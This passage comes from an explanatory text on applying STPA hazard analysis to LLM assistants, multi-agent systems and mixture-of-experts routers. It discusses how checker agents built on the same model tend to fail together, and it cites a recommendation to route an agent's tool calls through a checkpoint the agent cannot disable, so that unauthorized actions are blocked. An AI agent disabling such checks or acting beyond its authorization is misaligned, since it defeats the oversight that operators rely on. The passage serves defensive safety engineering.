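In the maintenance example, the dangerous command is an instruction to follow the old procedure. In the fourth step, engineers might find that the assistant receives no feedback when a newer procedure replaces an old one. They could then add a check of the procedure's date without having to find a fault in the language model. Schmitt and colleagues mention that Murphy applied STPA to an AI chatbot in 2024.

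Interactions matter even more when several AI agents work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) links common arrangements of agents to the failures most likely to emerge from each. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If two checkers each miss one error in 100, about one error in 10,000 will get past both when they fail independently, but one in 100 will when they always miss the same errors. Two expert pools that depend on the same attention layers could have a similar problem.

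STPA can cover harms that a worksheet of modules would miss, but an analyst using it would normally treat the whole network as a single controller. An analyst might try to apply it inside a mixture-of-experts model by treating the router's choices as commands, but the fit is imperfect because the router in a standard layer receives no feedback from the experts before their output joins the residual stream. An analyst who chooses STPA therefore accepts that the most useful boundary may lie outside the network, where the remedies often are too. Pan and colleagues recommend sending an agent's tool calls and external messages through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable, which can block an unauthorized action regardless of which modules produced it.
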